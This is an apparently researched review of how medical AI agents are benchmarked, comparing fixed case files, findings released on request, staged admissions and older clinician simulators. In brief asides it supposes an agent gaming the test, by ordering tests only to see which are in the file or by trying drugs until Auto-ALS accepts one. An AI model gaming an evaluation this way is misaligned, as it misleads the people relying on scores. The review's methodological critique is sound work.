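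On the 56 most recent cases, twenty-one physicians correctly diagnosed an average of 19.9%, at an average cost of $2,963. They were generalists who weren't allowed to look anything up, and the journal had chosen the cases for their difficulty. The AI system's fourfold advantage in accuracy holds under those conditions, but a hospital would have called in a specialist for such cases.

The benchmark measures cost but not time, so its scoring favours the slower approach of ordering tests one at a time. In a side experiment on the 56 most recent cases, MAI-DxO was 83.9% accurate both when it could order several tests in a turn and when it had to order them singly. Ordering singly cost $3,991 per case, about a fifth less than the $5,084 for ordering in batches. Clinicians who reviewed the set-up considered batches more realistic, partly because patients then wait less for results, and Nori and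 colleagues used batches for their main results despite the higher cost.

### Tests that nobody recorded

A case report contains the tests that the treating doctors ordered, and an agent will often request others. In pilot studies, Nori and colleagues found that a significant fraction of requests from both physicians and models were for details missing from the published case. The simulator can refuse such a request, report that the result is normal, or invent a result.

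*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 journal cases, reports any undocumented test as unavailable, much as ClinEnv does. This reply can reveal information about the diagnosis as well as which tests the treating doctors chose. Suppose the agent suspects tuberculosis and orders a culture. The case reports end with an established diagnosis, often confirmed by a laboratory, so if the patient had tuberculosis, the file would almost certainly include a culture. "Unavailable" therefore comes close to ruling the disease out immediately, whereas a real culture takes weeks and misses some infections. Nori and colleagues initially used the reply "Not Available" but dropped it because it signalled which requests departed from the documented workup and discouraged reasonable alternatives.

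In the AgentClinic preprint, findings missing from the case file default to "normal", which can hide a basic sign of illness. The file for the man with the clot in his lung lists his temperature, blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate, but not his oxygen saturation. Any doctor would check this in a breathless patient, and a pulmonary embolism often lowers it. An agent that asks for it may be told that it is normal, and would then have good reason to doubt the correct diagnosis.

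*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The simulator replies that a test missing from the record was "not performed yet", but the patient denies having any symptom that is missing. Like a normal reading given for a missing test, a denial can be wrong, because the writer of the case may have left the symptom out.

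When the written case lacks a finding the agent asks for, the gatekeeper in the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark invents one that fits the rest of the case and doesn't tell the agent. Nori and colleagues published one transcript with the invented answers marked. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling who had Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder in which abnormal immune cells build up in the tissues. The gatekeeper invented 12 of its 21 answers.

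Some of those invented findings determined how the encounter went. MAI-DxO's initial working diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, another cause of thickened tissue, and it ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4. The gatekeeper invented a normal result, and Erdheim–Chester disease moved to the top of the agent's list. The agent then ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays, and the gatekeeper invented results typical of Erdheim–Chester disease for both. A genuine result from the file, a BRAF gene mutation, was consistent with them, and the agent gave the correct diagnosis.

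Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, real and invented, for hints. They flagged eight as possible problems but judged that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the answers contain no obvious hints, but weaker evidence that they are realistic as a set, because each answer can be plausible on its own while together they fit the diagnosis too closely. Real biopsies sometimes miss the diseased tissue, and real blood tests sometimes give false positives. A gatekeeper that has been given the diagnosis is unlikely to invent such errors, so its patients may be easier to diagnose than the real ones were. Researchers could measure the difference by running the same cases with and without invented findings.

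A default of "normal" seems the worst of the three because it can contradict the illness the file describes. Refusal is better for comparing agents on documented facts, provided nobody trains an agent on the same simulator. An agent trained that way could learn to order confirmatory tests just to see which ones are in the file.

### The same case, complete or on request

An experimenter can measure how well an agent gathers evidence by giving it the same case twice, once as a complete file and once with findings provided only on request. Zhan and colleagues tested 15 models this way on 468 cases, divided equally among six clinical areas. When the agent had to request findings, it began with the patient's basic details and main complaint and could make up to ten requests, one per turn.

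The models' average accuracy fell from 48.1% with the full file to 35.3% when findings were given only on request, a loss of more than a quarter of their correct diagnoses. The paper reports the drop as 12.75%, but its table of scores shows that this is a difference in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model with the full file, fell from 65.2% to 49.4%.

Models that did well with the full file did not always do well when they had to request the evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, scored 47.0% with the full file, ahead of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at 42.5%. When the models had to request the evidence, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell to 23.3% and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to 34.0%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models trained this way had learned to reason about facts they were given, but had not learned to decide what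 to ask next.

Zhan and colleagues also asked each model to cite three pieces of evidence that it had obtained. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct diagnosis in 49.4% of cases but fully adequate evidence in only 42.5%, so in at least 6.9% of cases it was right without fully adequate evidence. The grader, DeepSeek-v3, had also structured the case files and was one of the 15 models tested. The researchers call for doctors to check the grading.

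Ravenda and colleagues made the same comparison with newer models and found larger losses. Their agent starts with a one-sentence referral and has 50 turns. The simulated patient answers briefly, in lay language, and volunteers nothing. Partly correct diagnoses count as successes in the scores below.

| Model | Complete file | On request | Loss, in points | Reading GLM's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
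| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | (its own) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

Partial credit matters here. GLM 5.3 Flash, the best model on request, named the exact disease in only 36.6% of cases.

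The last column comes from an experiment that tests the models' reasoning separately from their questioning. Ravenda and colleagues took GLM's conversations, removed its diagnoses, and had each of the other models finish the encounter as if it had asked the questions itself. Every model improved. Llama 4 Scout rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, recovering about 70% of what it had lost. GPT-6 Luna slightly outscored GLM on GLM's conversations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its weakness when it had to request findings was therefore mostly in the questions it chose. It used nearly all of its 50 turns, so it wasn't asking too few.

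The patient is the same in both conditions, so none of these losses comes from a worsening illness or a failed treatment. They mainly measure how well the agent gathers evidence. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the whole difference to evidence gathering, which goes a little too far because the conditions also differ in two other ways. A complete file shows which tests the treating doctors chose to order, which hints at what they suspected, and an agent that must request findings has to keep track of a long conversation. Even with GLM's questions, GPT-6 Luna stayed 27.6 points below its score on the full file. Some of that gap comes from evidence that GLM never obtained, and some may come from these other differences.

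The losses in *Hx2Dx* average about 31 points, more than twice the figure from Zhan and colleagues. One likely reason is that each request returns less information in *Hx2Dx*. An agent in Zhan's study can request the whole history of the present illness in one turn, while the patient in *Hx2Dx* reveals it one answer at a time. The cases, models and grading also differ, so neither number is a general measure of how much diagnostic skill depends on asking for information.

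Both groups use "dynamic" to mean that findings are released on request, and neither lets the patient change. Other papers use the word just as loosely. ClinDEF, presented as a dynamic evaluation framework, generates new cases from a database of diseases and has a model interview a simulated patient about each one. In DynamiCare (2025), a team of specialist models questions a patient built from hospital records, and the team changes from round to round. In both, the conversation takes many turns, but the illness stays as written.

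### A time course already in the file

A fixed case can still describe events that took weeks. One encounter in the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark opens with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around one tonsil. The summary includes the sentence "Symptoms did not abate with antimicrobial therapy." The failed treatment makes an ordinary bacterial infection less likely, and in the published example the agent later suspects a cancer.

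That clue exists because her real doctors, not the agent, chose the drug, decided how long to wait, and recognised that it had failed. An agent seeing her on the first day would have had to decide whether to give an antibiotic. Interpreting a failed treatment is a useful skill, and a fixed case can test it. But a high score on such a case could easily be mistaken for evidence that the agent can manage a treatment over time.

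The woman with Erdheim–Chester disease had a similar history. Her swelling had partly improved on a higher dose of diuretic, and she had already had a CT scan and, a week later, an MRI. The opening summary included the main finding of her scans, thickened tissue around the heart and blood vessels, so other people had selected much of the relevant information before the agent began.

A fixed case file also ignores when each finding became available. In *Hx2Dx*, a test's result depends only on which test the agent requests, so an agent can order a biopsy on its first turn even if the real doctors took it late in the illness. Zhan and colleagues put case reports with several visits and an evolving disease into the same six sections as short exam questions. Models averaged under 35% on those reports, against more than 50% on exam-style cases. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap to length and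 irrelevant detail, but combining several visits into one set of sections could also have made the cases harder to follow.

### Strengths and limits

Researchers can compare full disclosure with release on request only when the patient is fixed, because a changing patient's later findings depend on what the agent does and so cannot be handed over in advance. Fixed cases also take little money and time to run. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents per case, and their physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each one. The journal's diagnoses also came from the teams that treated the patients, who often confirmed them by examining tissue under a microscope.

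Those cases are unusual, however. None of the patients in the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would find disease where there is none. Models may also have seen published cases in training. Nori and colleagues kept their 56 newest cases hidden until they had settled their methods, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. *Hx2Dx* uses cases going back to 1992 and does not break down scores by publication date. A model that has memorised a case will probably recognise it more easily from the complete file than from a one-sentence referral, which would exaggerate the losses in the table.

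Case selection also removes much of what an agent acting alone would face. Ravenda and colleagues excluded patients who couldn't speak, including those in a coma or on a ventilator. That makes sense for a test of interviewing, but these patients are among the most likely to change within minutes. Zhan and colleagues filtered out exam questions about what to do next for the patient. In AgentClinic, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, *Hx2Dx* and Zhan's benchmark, the agent can ask questions, order tests and name a diagnosis, but it can't give a drug. An agent could correctly diagnose the 29-year-old woman without showing whether it would have prescribed the antibiotic or noticed that it wasn't working.

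## Experiments in which a case advances through prepared stages

In a staged case, the agent might see a patient in the emergency department and then on a ward the next day, with new findings prepared for each stage. The treatment it chooses can't change those findings, but in some designs its actions affect whether the case moves to the next stage.

### A second opinion at three points

In the simplest version, researchers ask a model for its opinion as the record grows. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did this in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), which *Science* published in 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. They used the records of 79 real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, and two attending physicians each listed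 likely diagnoses at triage, at the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely tell.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

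The percentages are the share of patients whose list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. o1's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and three at admission. The Slop, a news site, reports slightly different figures for the journal version, with 76 patients and a triage score of 67% for o1 against 50% to 55% for the physicians.

In this experiment o1 ordered no tests and gave no treatment, so it did nothing that could have changed the next stage. This suits a test of second opinions, because in practice another doctor would make the decisions. But o1's higher score at admission depended on tests that other people chose. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and point out that emergency decisions are often about how urgent the case is, how to manage it immediately and where the patient should go next.

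### ClinEnv: an admission as a series of decisions

In ClinEnv, released in June 2026, the model has to make the decisions itself. Lu and colleagues built it from 3,509 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from the same Boston hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each discharge note, listed the decisions the doctors had made, and located each one in the timeline of the admission. Each stage covers the records between one decision and the next, and stops just before the doctors acted. The admissions contain 9,297 stages and 26,043 decisions in total. About half of the admissions have three or more stages, and the longest have nine. In the last stage, the model usually has to give the discharge diagnoses.

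The agent starts each stage with no new clinical data and can question up to four information agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. One plays the patient, and another plays a nurse who reports vital signs, fluids and drugs given. A third acts as the laboratory and returns nothing for tests not on record. The fourth provides summaries from earlier admissions. The agent has up to 60 turns per stage to gather information and submit its decisions. Its instructions specify how many decisions of each type are due.

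In one admission, a woman had chest wall pain, fatigue and anaemia. Her doctors examined her stomach with an endoscope, later started iron tablets, and then added tramadol, a painkiller, for rib pain. In a published run, GPT-5.4 requested information about her symptoms, ordered a blood count, and correctly chose the endoscopy. It had already been given the information that exactly one procedure was due, which made the choice easier.

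In the next stage, GPT-5.4 asked the patient whether she had had an endoscopy. She had, but she didn't think so, and the nurse found no record of one. She also said that her chest pain had gone, which fits poorly with the tramadol her doctors were about to start. The blood results had been updated, but the patient agent works from her background and the history taken at admission, which don't change between stages. Where her account did change, the language model seems to have improvised.

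GPT-5.4 then ordered ferrous sulfate. The real doctors had ordered ferrous gluconate, a different iron salt.

### Scoring against the treatment on record

ClinEnv compares the agent's decisions with the recorded ones and reports an *F1 score*. This combines *precision*, the share of the agent's decisions that match the record, with *recall*, the share of the recorded decisions that the agent matched:

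F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the record contains three decisions and an agent submits four, two of which match, its precision is 50%, its recall is 67%, and its F1 is 0.57. An agent in ClinEnv is told how many decisions to submit, so its precision and recall should be equal, in which case F1 is the average credit per decision.

A drug that isn't an exact match earns 0.8 if it is from the right chemical subgroup and 0.6 if it is from the right pharmacological class, so ferrous sulfate should earn 0.8. The action must also match, so an agent that stops a drug when the doctors started it gets no credit.

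The best model, GPT-5.4, had an F1 of 0.31 across all stages. It scored 0.51 on stages that asked only for diagnoses and 0.17 on stages that asked for management (drugs or procedures). The other six models also scored lower on management than on diagnosis.

| Model | All stages | Diagnosis only | Management | First stage | Intermediate stages | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.511 | 0.172 | 0.214 | 0.115 | 0.473 |
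| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.258 | 0.440 | 0.139 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.429 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.254 | 0.416 | 0.147 | 0.165 | 0.134 | 0.397 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.228 | 0.383 | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.226 | 0.358 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.124 | 0.346 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.202 | 0.325 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.094 | 0.305 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.197 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.330 |

The last three columns cover admissions with more than one stage. Scores rise in the final stage because 89% of final stages ask only for diagnoses.

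Lu and colleagues conclude that diagnosing a condition is far easier for these models than deciding what to do about it. That is probably true, but ClinEnv exaggerates the difference because its most common diagnoses are long-standing conditions such as high blood pressure, raised cholesterol and diabetes, many of which the agent can find in the patient's history. By the final stage, the agent can also infer diagnoses from what the doctors did, since a patient on insulin, for example, very likely has diabetes.

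Management decisions also often have more than one good answer. A doctor could reasonably have treated the rib pain with something other than tramadol. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible alternative may count as a miss, and they report no scores for doctors on the same cases. An F1 of 0.17 therefore means that GPT-5.4 rarely did what this hospital did, but it doesn't measure how often the model's choices would have harmed anyone.

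### Why scores fall in later stages

GPT-5.4's F1 on management decisions fell from 0.21 in the first management stage to below 0.03 by the fourth. The number of questions it asked rose from about four per stage to more than fifty, while the share of key facts it uncovered stayed near 45%. Lu and colleagues infer that the models have trouble with late-stage reasoning, since they could still obtain the information.

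Other explanations are possible. Only long admissions have a fourth management stage, so the later scores come from a different group of patients. Later decisions may also be harder to predict from a chart. For example, the woman's painkiller at the third stage may be harder to predict than her endoscopy for anaemia at the first. A fairer comparison would follow the same admissions from stage to stage and ask doctors to make the same decisions.

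The agent's own earlier mistakes are a less likely cause, because before each new stage ClinEnv replaces the agent's submitted decisions in the conversation with the ones the real doctors made. The agent keeps only its earlier questions and the answers. Every model therefore begins the fourth stage with the same treatment history.

### When the agent and the record disagree

This reset creates a mismatch whenever the agent chooses a different treatment from the real doctors. Suppose ClinEnv included the pneumonia patient's admission from earlier sections. On the first evening, her real doctors start one drug, an antibiotic. The agent suspects heart failure and instead orders a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, so it scores zero for this decision.

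The software then replaces the diuretic with the antibiotic and opens the next stage, set two days later. Her fever has gone and her oxygen saturation is 95%. Without the antibiotic, which the agent didn't give her, she might by now be in intensive care. The agent never sees her get worse, so the test can't show whether it would have noticed her decline and changed its decision.

The agent has lost some credit, but no more than it would for choosing the wrong laxative, because ClinEnv's scoring doesn't weight decisions by the harm a mistake could do.

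The agent has also learned that the doctors gave an antibiotic and that the patient got better, so it has the result of a treatment that someone else tested. If it has to give her diagnoses in the final stage, it can answer "pneumonia" and receive full credit even though it treated her for heart failure. This is another reason to be careful when interpreting the gap between 0.51 and 0.17.

The software at least gives the agent the doctors' decision to use the antibiotic. Without that information, the agent would reasonably have concluded at the next stage that the diuretic had worked.

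The mismatch can also count against a good agent. If the agent orders the antibiotic on the first evening but the real doctors waited until morning, the next stage still presents a patient who deteriorated overnight. The agent then has to manage a decline that its own order might have prevented. Researchers can try to estimate the outcome of earlier treatment from other patients' records, but this patient's record doesn't contain it.

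### The case for resetting to the record

Lu and colleagues reset the case so that later stages follow what happened in the hospital. The readings are therefore real measurements of a patient who received the hospital's treatments, and the experiment doesn't rely on a simulated lung. If a language model generated the next two days instead, the patient might recover too quickly or have a blood count that didn't fit the fever.

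The reset also prevents one early error from spoiling every later measurement. If an agent got each decision right 80% of the time, and any error threw the case off course, only 51% of its cases would reach the fourth decision intact (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The test would be a poor measure of how well it makes fourth decisions, because in the other cases it would be dealing with the consequences of earlier errors. With a reset, researchers can compare all agents on the same fourth decision.

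This design is good for measuring single decisions at different points in a long admission. It can't measure how an agent would do over a whole admission on its own, because a hospital wouldn't correct the agent's orders overnight. Scores at later stages would presumably be even lower if the agent's earlier mistakes carried over.

### Cases that wait for the agent

ClinEnv moves to the next stage regardless of what the agent submits. In some other designs, such as that of *Seeing Is Not Acting*, the contents of the next stage are fixed, but the agent may have to do something before that stage opens.

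*Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedSP1000, a benchmark built from 1,638 standardized patient cases and related simulations. A *standardized patient* is an actor who portrays the same illness in the same way for every medical student. The source material comes from MedEdPORTAL, a peer-reviewed collection of teaching materials. One language model plays the patient. Another, the environment controller, supplies examination and test results and moves the case forward only when the source script allows it, so all agents face the same course of illness.

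The scoring covers the whole encounter, with 24,602 checklist items in total. In the published example, a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, develops slurred speech and a weak arm. The agent checks the brain scan, blood clotting and blood pressure, then starts alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, and gets credit for giving it in time. The checklist also includes giving labetalol, which lowers blood pressure, if the systolic pressure is above 185 before the alteplase. The controller reports 175/90 in this exchange, so the item is fair only if the script has a higher pressure at another point.

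GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models tested, completing 60.4% of the checklist items, and the best specialised medical model completed 40.0%. No model reached 30% on items about recognising and learning from its own errors. On a subset of cases, extra computation barely helped GPT-5.5, whose score rose from 67.1% to 67.8% when choosing the best of several attempts and to 68.0% with a simulated team of specialists.

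Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 completed runs and rated them highly on criteria that included whether the controller had advanced the case correctly. Their ratings support the claim that MedSP1000 follows its scripts. Liang and colleagues conclude that current models are not reliable enough for safe use in clinical practice. The models omitted many things that medical teachers expect, but it is hard to say how bad a score of 60.4% is without knowing what a student would score on the same items.

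Making a case wait for a particular action also has drawbacks. If a script requires oxygen before the next scene, an agent that never gives oxygen may never see the later findings, and may lose marks for failing to act on them. An agent that tries several treatments until the scene changes learns which one the script required, while a patient in a real emergency would have been getting worse during those attempts.

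### Follow-up visits written in advance

Outside hospital, stages can be weeks apart. A version of Google's AMIE manages patients over several visits. Its developers compared it with primary care physicians in an examination-style study of 100 invented scenarios, and specialist physicians rated the results. This is one of the two *Nature* studies mentioned at the start, in which AI agents matched or beat physicians.

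*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes how the developers used another 20 scenarios to tune the part of AMIE that plans care. Each scenario has three visits, and each visit has its own written case description, a list of relevant guidelines and a reference plan. The planning component received the case descriptions directly. The scenario's author therefore wrote the findings at the second visit, and AMIE's plan at the first visit had no effect on them.

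Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared AMIE's plans with the reference plans and chose AMIE's on average 75% to 95% of the time, depending on the criterion and the version of the planner. The developers treat these figures with caution because automated judges tend to favour text written by language models. They used the comparison mainly to choose between versions of their own system, a purpose it suits better.

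A prewritten second visit can miss harm caused by a decision at the first, as one of AMIE's sample plans shows. The fictional patient has headaches caused by a phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones. AMIE orders blood and urine tests that could reveal the tumour, suggests paracetamol, and schedules a follow-up in one to two weeks. The developers comment that it could have explicitly considered whether he was in a hypertensive crisis, in which very high blood pressure can damage organs within hours. If he was, sending him home could be disastrous, but a second visit written in advance would still have him arrive at the clinic as scheduled.

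Visits written in advance can test whether an agent remembers the earlier conversation, interprets new results and revises its plan. An examiner can also grade the first plan directly and mark down a dangerous delay. A later single-visit feasibility study tested AMIE with real patients at urgent care appointments. AMIE took histories and suggested possible diagnoses while human supervisors watched every conversation, and the supervisors didn't need to stop any.

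### MIRA: treatment at the end of the encounter

In the other *Nature* study, *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Kather and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an agent based on GPT-4o that writes its own orders in a simulated hospital record system. They ran it on 574 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV covering eight target diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. MIRA interviews a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, requests procedures and admits the patient. It diagnosed 88.9% of cases correctly, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

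Ten physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patients. The first group had four residents and two specialists. After peer reviewers objected that this group didn't represent experienced doctors, Kather's team added four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years' experience. MIRA diagnosed more accurately than both groups, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). It also ordered 51% of the blood tests on record, while the physicians ordered roughly 28% to 35%. The extra tests gave MIRA more information without delaying the patient's treatment.

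Drug orders show how much a score against the record depends on the scoring rules. In the first version of the study, MIRA matched 94.6% of the medicines that patients were taking before admission, and the physicians matched 5.1%. Many physicians had written "continue home medications", as doctors often do in an emergency department, but the scorer gave no credit for this phrase. Kather and colleagues later gave it full credit and report that MIRA was still more reliable. Even with that credit, the board-certified physicians disagreed with the record in 11.5% of these decisions. Deciding to continue a known medicine is much easier than deciding to start a new one, so doctors tested on ClinEnv would probably disagree with its record more often.

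The patient findings MIRA sees don't change in response to its treatment. One peer reviewer complained of a "static, sanitized environment that ignores temporal dynamics". The team replied that the order of events is preserved, because test results arrive only after MIRA requests them. But the requests only determine when MIRA sees findings that are already in the chart. The encounter also ends with admission, so there is no follow-up stage to show MIRA whether its treatment worked. The reviewer suggested having a clinician play the record system, adding realistic delays and supplying results for tests that nobody had run. The team considered this a good idea for a separate study.

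The choice of cases further reduced the role of time, because patients were included only if they had the target diagnosis both in the emergency department and at discharge. This makes the correct answer more certain, but it excludes patients whose illness became recognisable only during their stay. Every patient in the main set had also needed admission. To test whether MIRA could tell who needed admission, the team constructed 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, including some patients who could safely be sent home. MIRA missed none of the patients who needed admission.

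Kather and colleagues did not invent results because a simulator that did so would need to account for each patient's other illnesses and for how their medicines interact. One of their patients was taking 26 drugs, and a small error about any of them could affect every later decision. This is a strong objection to a simulator meant to cover all emergency patients, but a weaker one to a simulator of previously healthy people with a single acute illness.

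## Experiments in simulators built to train and examine clinicians

Medical examiners had to choose between fixed and changing patients decades before anyone tested an AI agent. From the 1960s, the National Board of Medical Examiners, which writes licensing tests for American doctors, used *patient-management problems*, paper cases that revealed their findings one at a time. A candidate read a short opening scene and a list of possible questions, examinations and tests, then rubbed a special pen over the blank space beside an item to make its answer appear. Because the answers were already on the page in invisible ink, candidates could uncover the same blood pressure whether they had treated the patient well or badly.

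The paper format had other weaknesses. Choosing a test from a list is easier than thinking of it unaided. The scoring tended to favour thoroughness, so a candidate who uncovered nearly everything could outscore an experienced doctor who needed only four answers. Scores also varied widely from problem to problem, so examiners needed many cases to learn much about one doctor.

The Board later developed computer cases, which became part of Step 3 of the USMLE in 1999. The candidate types each order instead of picking it from a list, then decides how far to advance the simulated clock. Results come back after a delay suited to the test, and the patient may improve or worsen in the meantime. The score depends on how the candidate's orders, their timing and their sequence compare with what experienced doctors consider good care for that case. For the pneumonia patient, giving antibiotics in the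 first simulated hour would score higher than giving the same antibiotics the next morning, and a risky procedure she didn't need would lower the score.

It is harder to establish how much information the changing patient adds. Candidates who do well on the computer cases also tend to do well on multiple-choice questions, but the correlation is imperfect. The cases may measure something extra, such as the ability to manage a patient over time. The difference could also be noise, since each candidate sees only about a dozen cases. Or it could come from the format, since typing orders is different from choosing among printed answers whether or not the patient changes. To isolate the effect of the change, an examiner would have to run the same case twice, once with the patient's condition held fixed.

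### When to stop testing and treat

A changing patient also makes it harder to score a request for information. Downs, Marasigan and colleagues (1999), in *Scoring performance on computer-based patient simulations*, describe a method they had developed two years earlier. The method scores each request for a finding using its *expected value of information*, which is how much the answer would improve the user's decision on average.

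Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of illness A and a 40% chance of illness B, and only the right treatment works. An agent that immediately treats for A is right 60% of the time. If it first runs a test that is correct in 90% of patients with either illness and follows the result, it is right 90% of the time, a gain of 30 percentage points. A second test that is correct in 70% of patients then adds nothing, because the agent should follow the first test whatever the second shows.

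In a fixed case, the first test is always worth ordering unless the scorer charges for it. With a patient who is getting worse, the agent also has to allow for the wait. If there is a chance *d* that she deteriorates beyond help before the result arrives, an agent that waits succeeds with probability

0.9 × (1 − d)

This is better than 60% only if *d* is below one third. If the illness progresses faster or the test takes longer, the agent should treat first. Immediate treatment looks even better if a wrong first choice does little harm, because the agent can watch how the patient responds and switch to the other drug.

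Kleinmuntz and Thomas (1987), in *The value of action and inference in dynamic decision making*, studied whether people recognise when treating first is the better strategy. Participants chose treatments to try to cure simulated patients with an unknown disease. Kleinmuntz and Thomas varied whether participants had a decision aid that made treatment results easier to interpret, and how risky the treatments were, which affected how much opportunity participants had to correct an earlier mistake.

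Both conditions affected performance. Most participants, however, did not adopt the treat-first strategy even when it would have given better results.

Kerstholt (1994), in *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, illustrates the two strategies with a doctor who suspects an infection. A "judgment-oriented" doctor orders tests to find the most likely disorder, then treats it. An "action-oriented" doctor starts an antibiotic, observes its effect, and continues with tests or another treatment if necessary. A fixed case allows only the judgment-oriented strategy, since the antibiotic has no effect to observe. An agent that favors this strategy, as most of Kleinmuntz and Thomas's participants did, would therefore score no lower for it in AgentClinic or the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark.

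Kleinmuntz had examined a similar task in 1985, with computer programs making the decisions. *Cognitive Heuristics and Feedback in a Dynamic Decision Environment* compares programs that follow simple rules of thumb with an upper benchmark based on statistical decision theory and a lower one based on random trial and error. The task's feedback features affected performance more than how strongly a symptom pointed to a disease or how common each disease was. If this also holds for AI agents, the agent that does best on fixed cases, where treatment gives no feedback, may not do best with patients who respond to treatment.

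### The same task, frozen and moving

Kerstholt and Pieters (1994), in *A comparison of decision making behaviour*, tested people on changing and static versions of a diagnostic task. Thirty-six participants had to work out why an athlete's fitness was falling and choose a treatment. In the changing version, they watched a graph of the athlete's fitness in real time and could see whether a treatment had worked. In the static version, they had no graph and made a single diagnosis within a time limit.

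When participants had plenty of time, they got better outcomes in the changing version, because they could correct a wrong treatment. But they diagnosed more slowly and combined the symptoms less accurately than participants in the static version. Under high time pressure, the advantage in outcomes disappeared, and participants worked faster and more accurately. Kerstholt and Pieters conclude that people work more carelessly when they know they can correct a mistake.

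A language model may have no comparable wish to save effort, so the explanation may not apply to it, but the measurement problem still does. In a simulation where the patient's condition changes, she can recover because the agent diagnosed her correctly or because it noticed its mistake in time. To tell which happened, an examiner has to score the diagnosis and the outcome separately.

In Kerstholt's own experiment, 30 students did a similar task in which some of the athlete's declines were false alarms that would correct themselves. The students asked about symptoms such as thirst or redness, then told the athlete to cool down, rest or drink. Kerstholt set the share of false alarms at 25%, 50% or 75%. As that share rose, the students waited longer before starting to diagnose, processed information more slowly and performed worse. A medical simulator in which every patient is seriously ill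 can't show whether an agent has this problem, because it never rewards the agent for leaving a patient alone.

### A simulator that does not carry out mistakes

Virtu-ALS, the training program on which Auto-ALS is based, is set in a three-dimensional hospital room where the user can read a monitor or press the buttons on a defibrillator. An AI agent would receive each view of the room as an image of 307,200 pixels. Liventsev and colleagues built Auto-ALS so that an agent could handle the medical emergency without interpreting images. Auto-ALS lets the agent choose from 34 actions, such as assessing the airway, giving adrenaline or charging the defibrillator, and reports what each assessment finds.

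Auto-ALS reveals a finding only if the agent has looked for it. If the patient has vomit in her airway, this stays part of the hidden state until the agent assesses the airway. Liventsev and colleagues consider this essential because knowing where to look is one of the main skills in resuscitation.

The fading weight that Auto-ALS gives to each finding is

exp(tᵢ − t)

where *t* is the present time and *tᵢ* is when the agent last saw finding *i*. Suppose the agent finds a clear airway at step 2 and vomit in it at step 5. At step 5 the first finding has a weight of 5% and the second a weight of 100%, so the agent can tell which is current.

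The scoring gives 1 point for finishing successfully, −1 for finishing in failure, a small penalty for each step, and another penalty for a "blunder". In Virtu-ALS, any decision that breaks the standard emergency protocol counts as a mistake. The program explains the mistake to the student and does not carry out the decision.

For a student this is reasonable, because the explanation is the lesson. For an agent that has to learn or demonstrate how it handles its own errors, the rule removes the errors. If *a* is an action that the program blocks, then in the notation of the decision model

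T(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, do nothing)

The patient's next state is the same as if the agent had not acted.

Midazolam, one of the drugs in Auto-ALS, is a sedative that can slow a patient's breathing. If an agent orders it for a drowsy patient when the protocol forbids it, the agent loses marks, but the simulated patient never receives the drug and breathes as before. A real patient might start to breathe too slowly, and her oxygen saturation would fall. The agent would have to notice the fall, connect it with the midazolam, and support her breathing with a mask and bag. In the simulator, the agent can learn from the lost marks not to order the drug in that situation, but it never sees the drug's effects or has to treat them.

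The rule can also penalize a harmless departure from the protocol as heavily as a fatal one, because Auto-ALS has only one kind of blunder. An unusual treatment that would have worked also counts as an error. An agent could even use the program as a safety check by trying drugs until the program accepts one, but it would have no such check in a hospital that let it act without approval.

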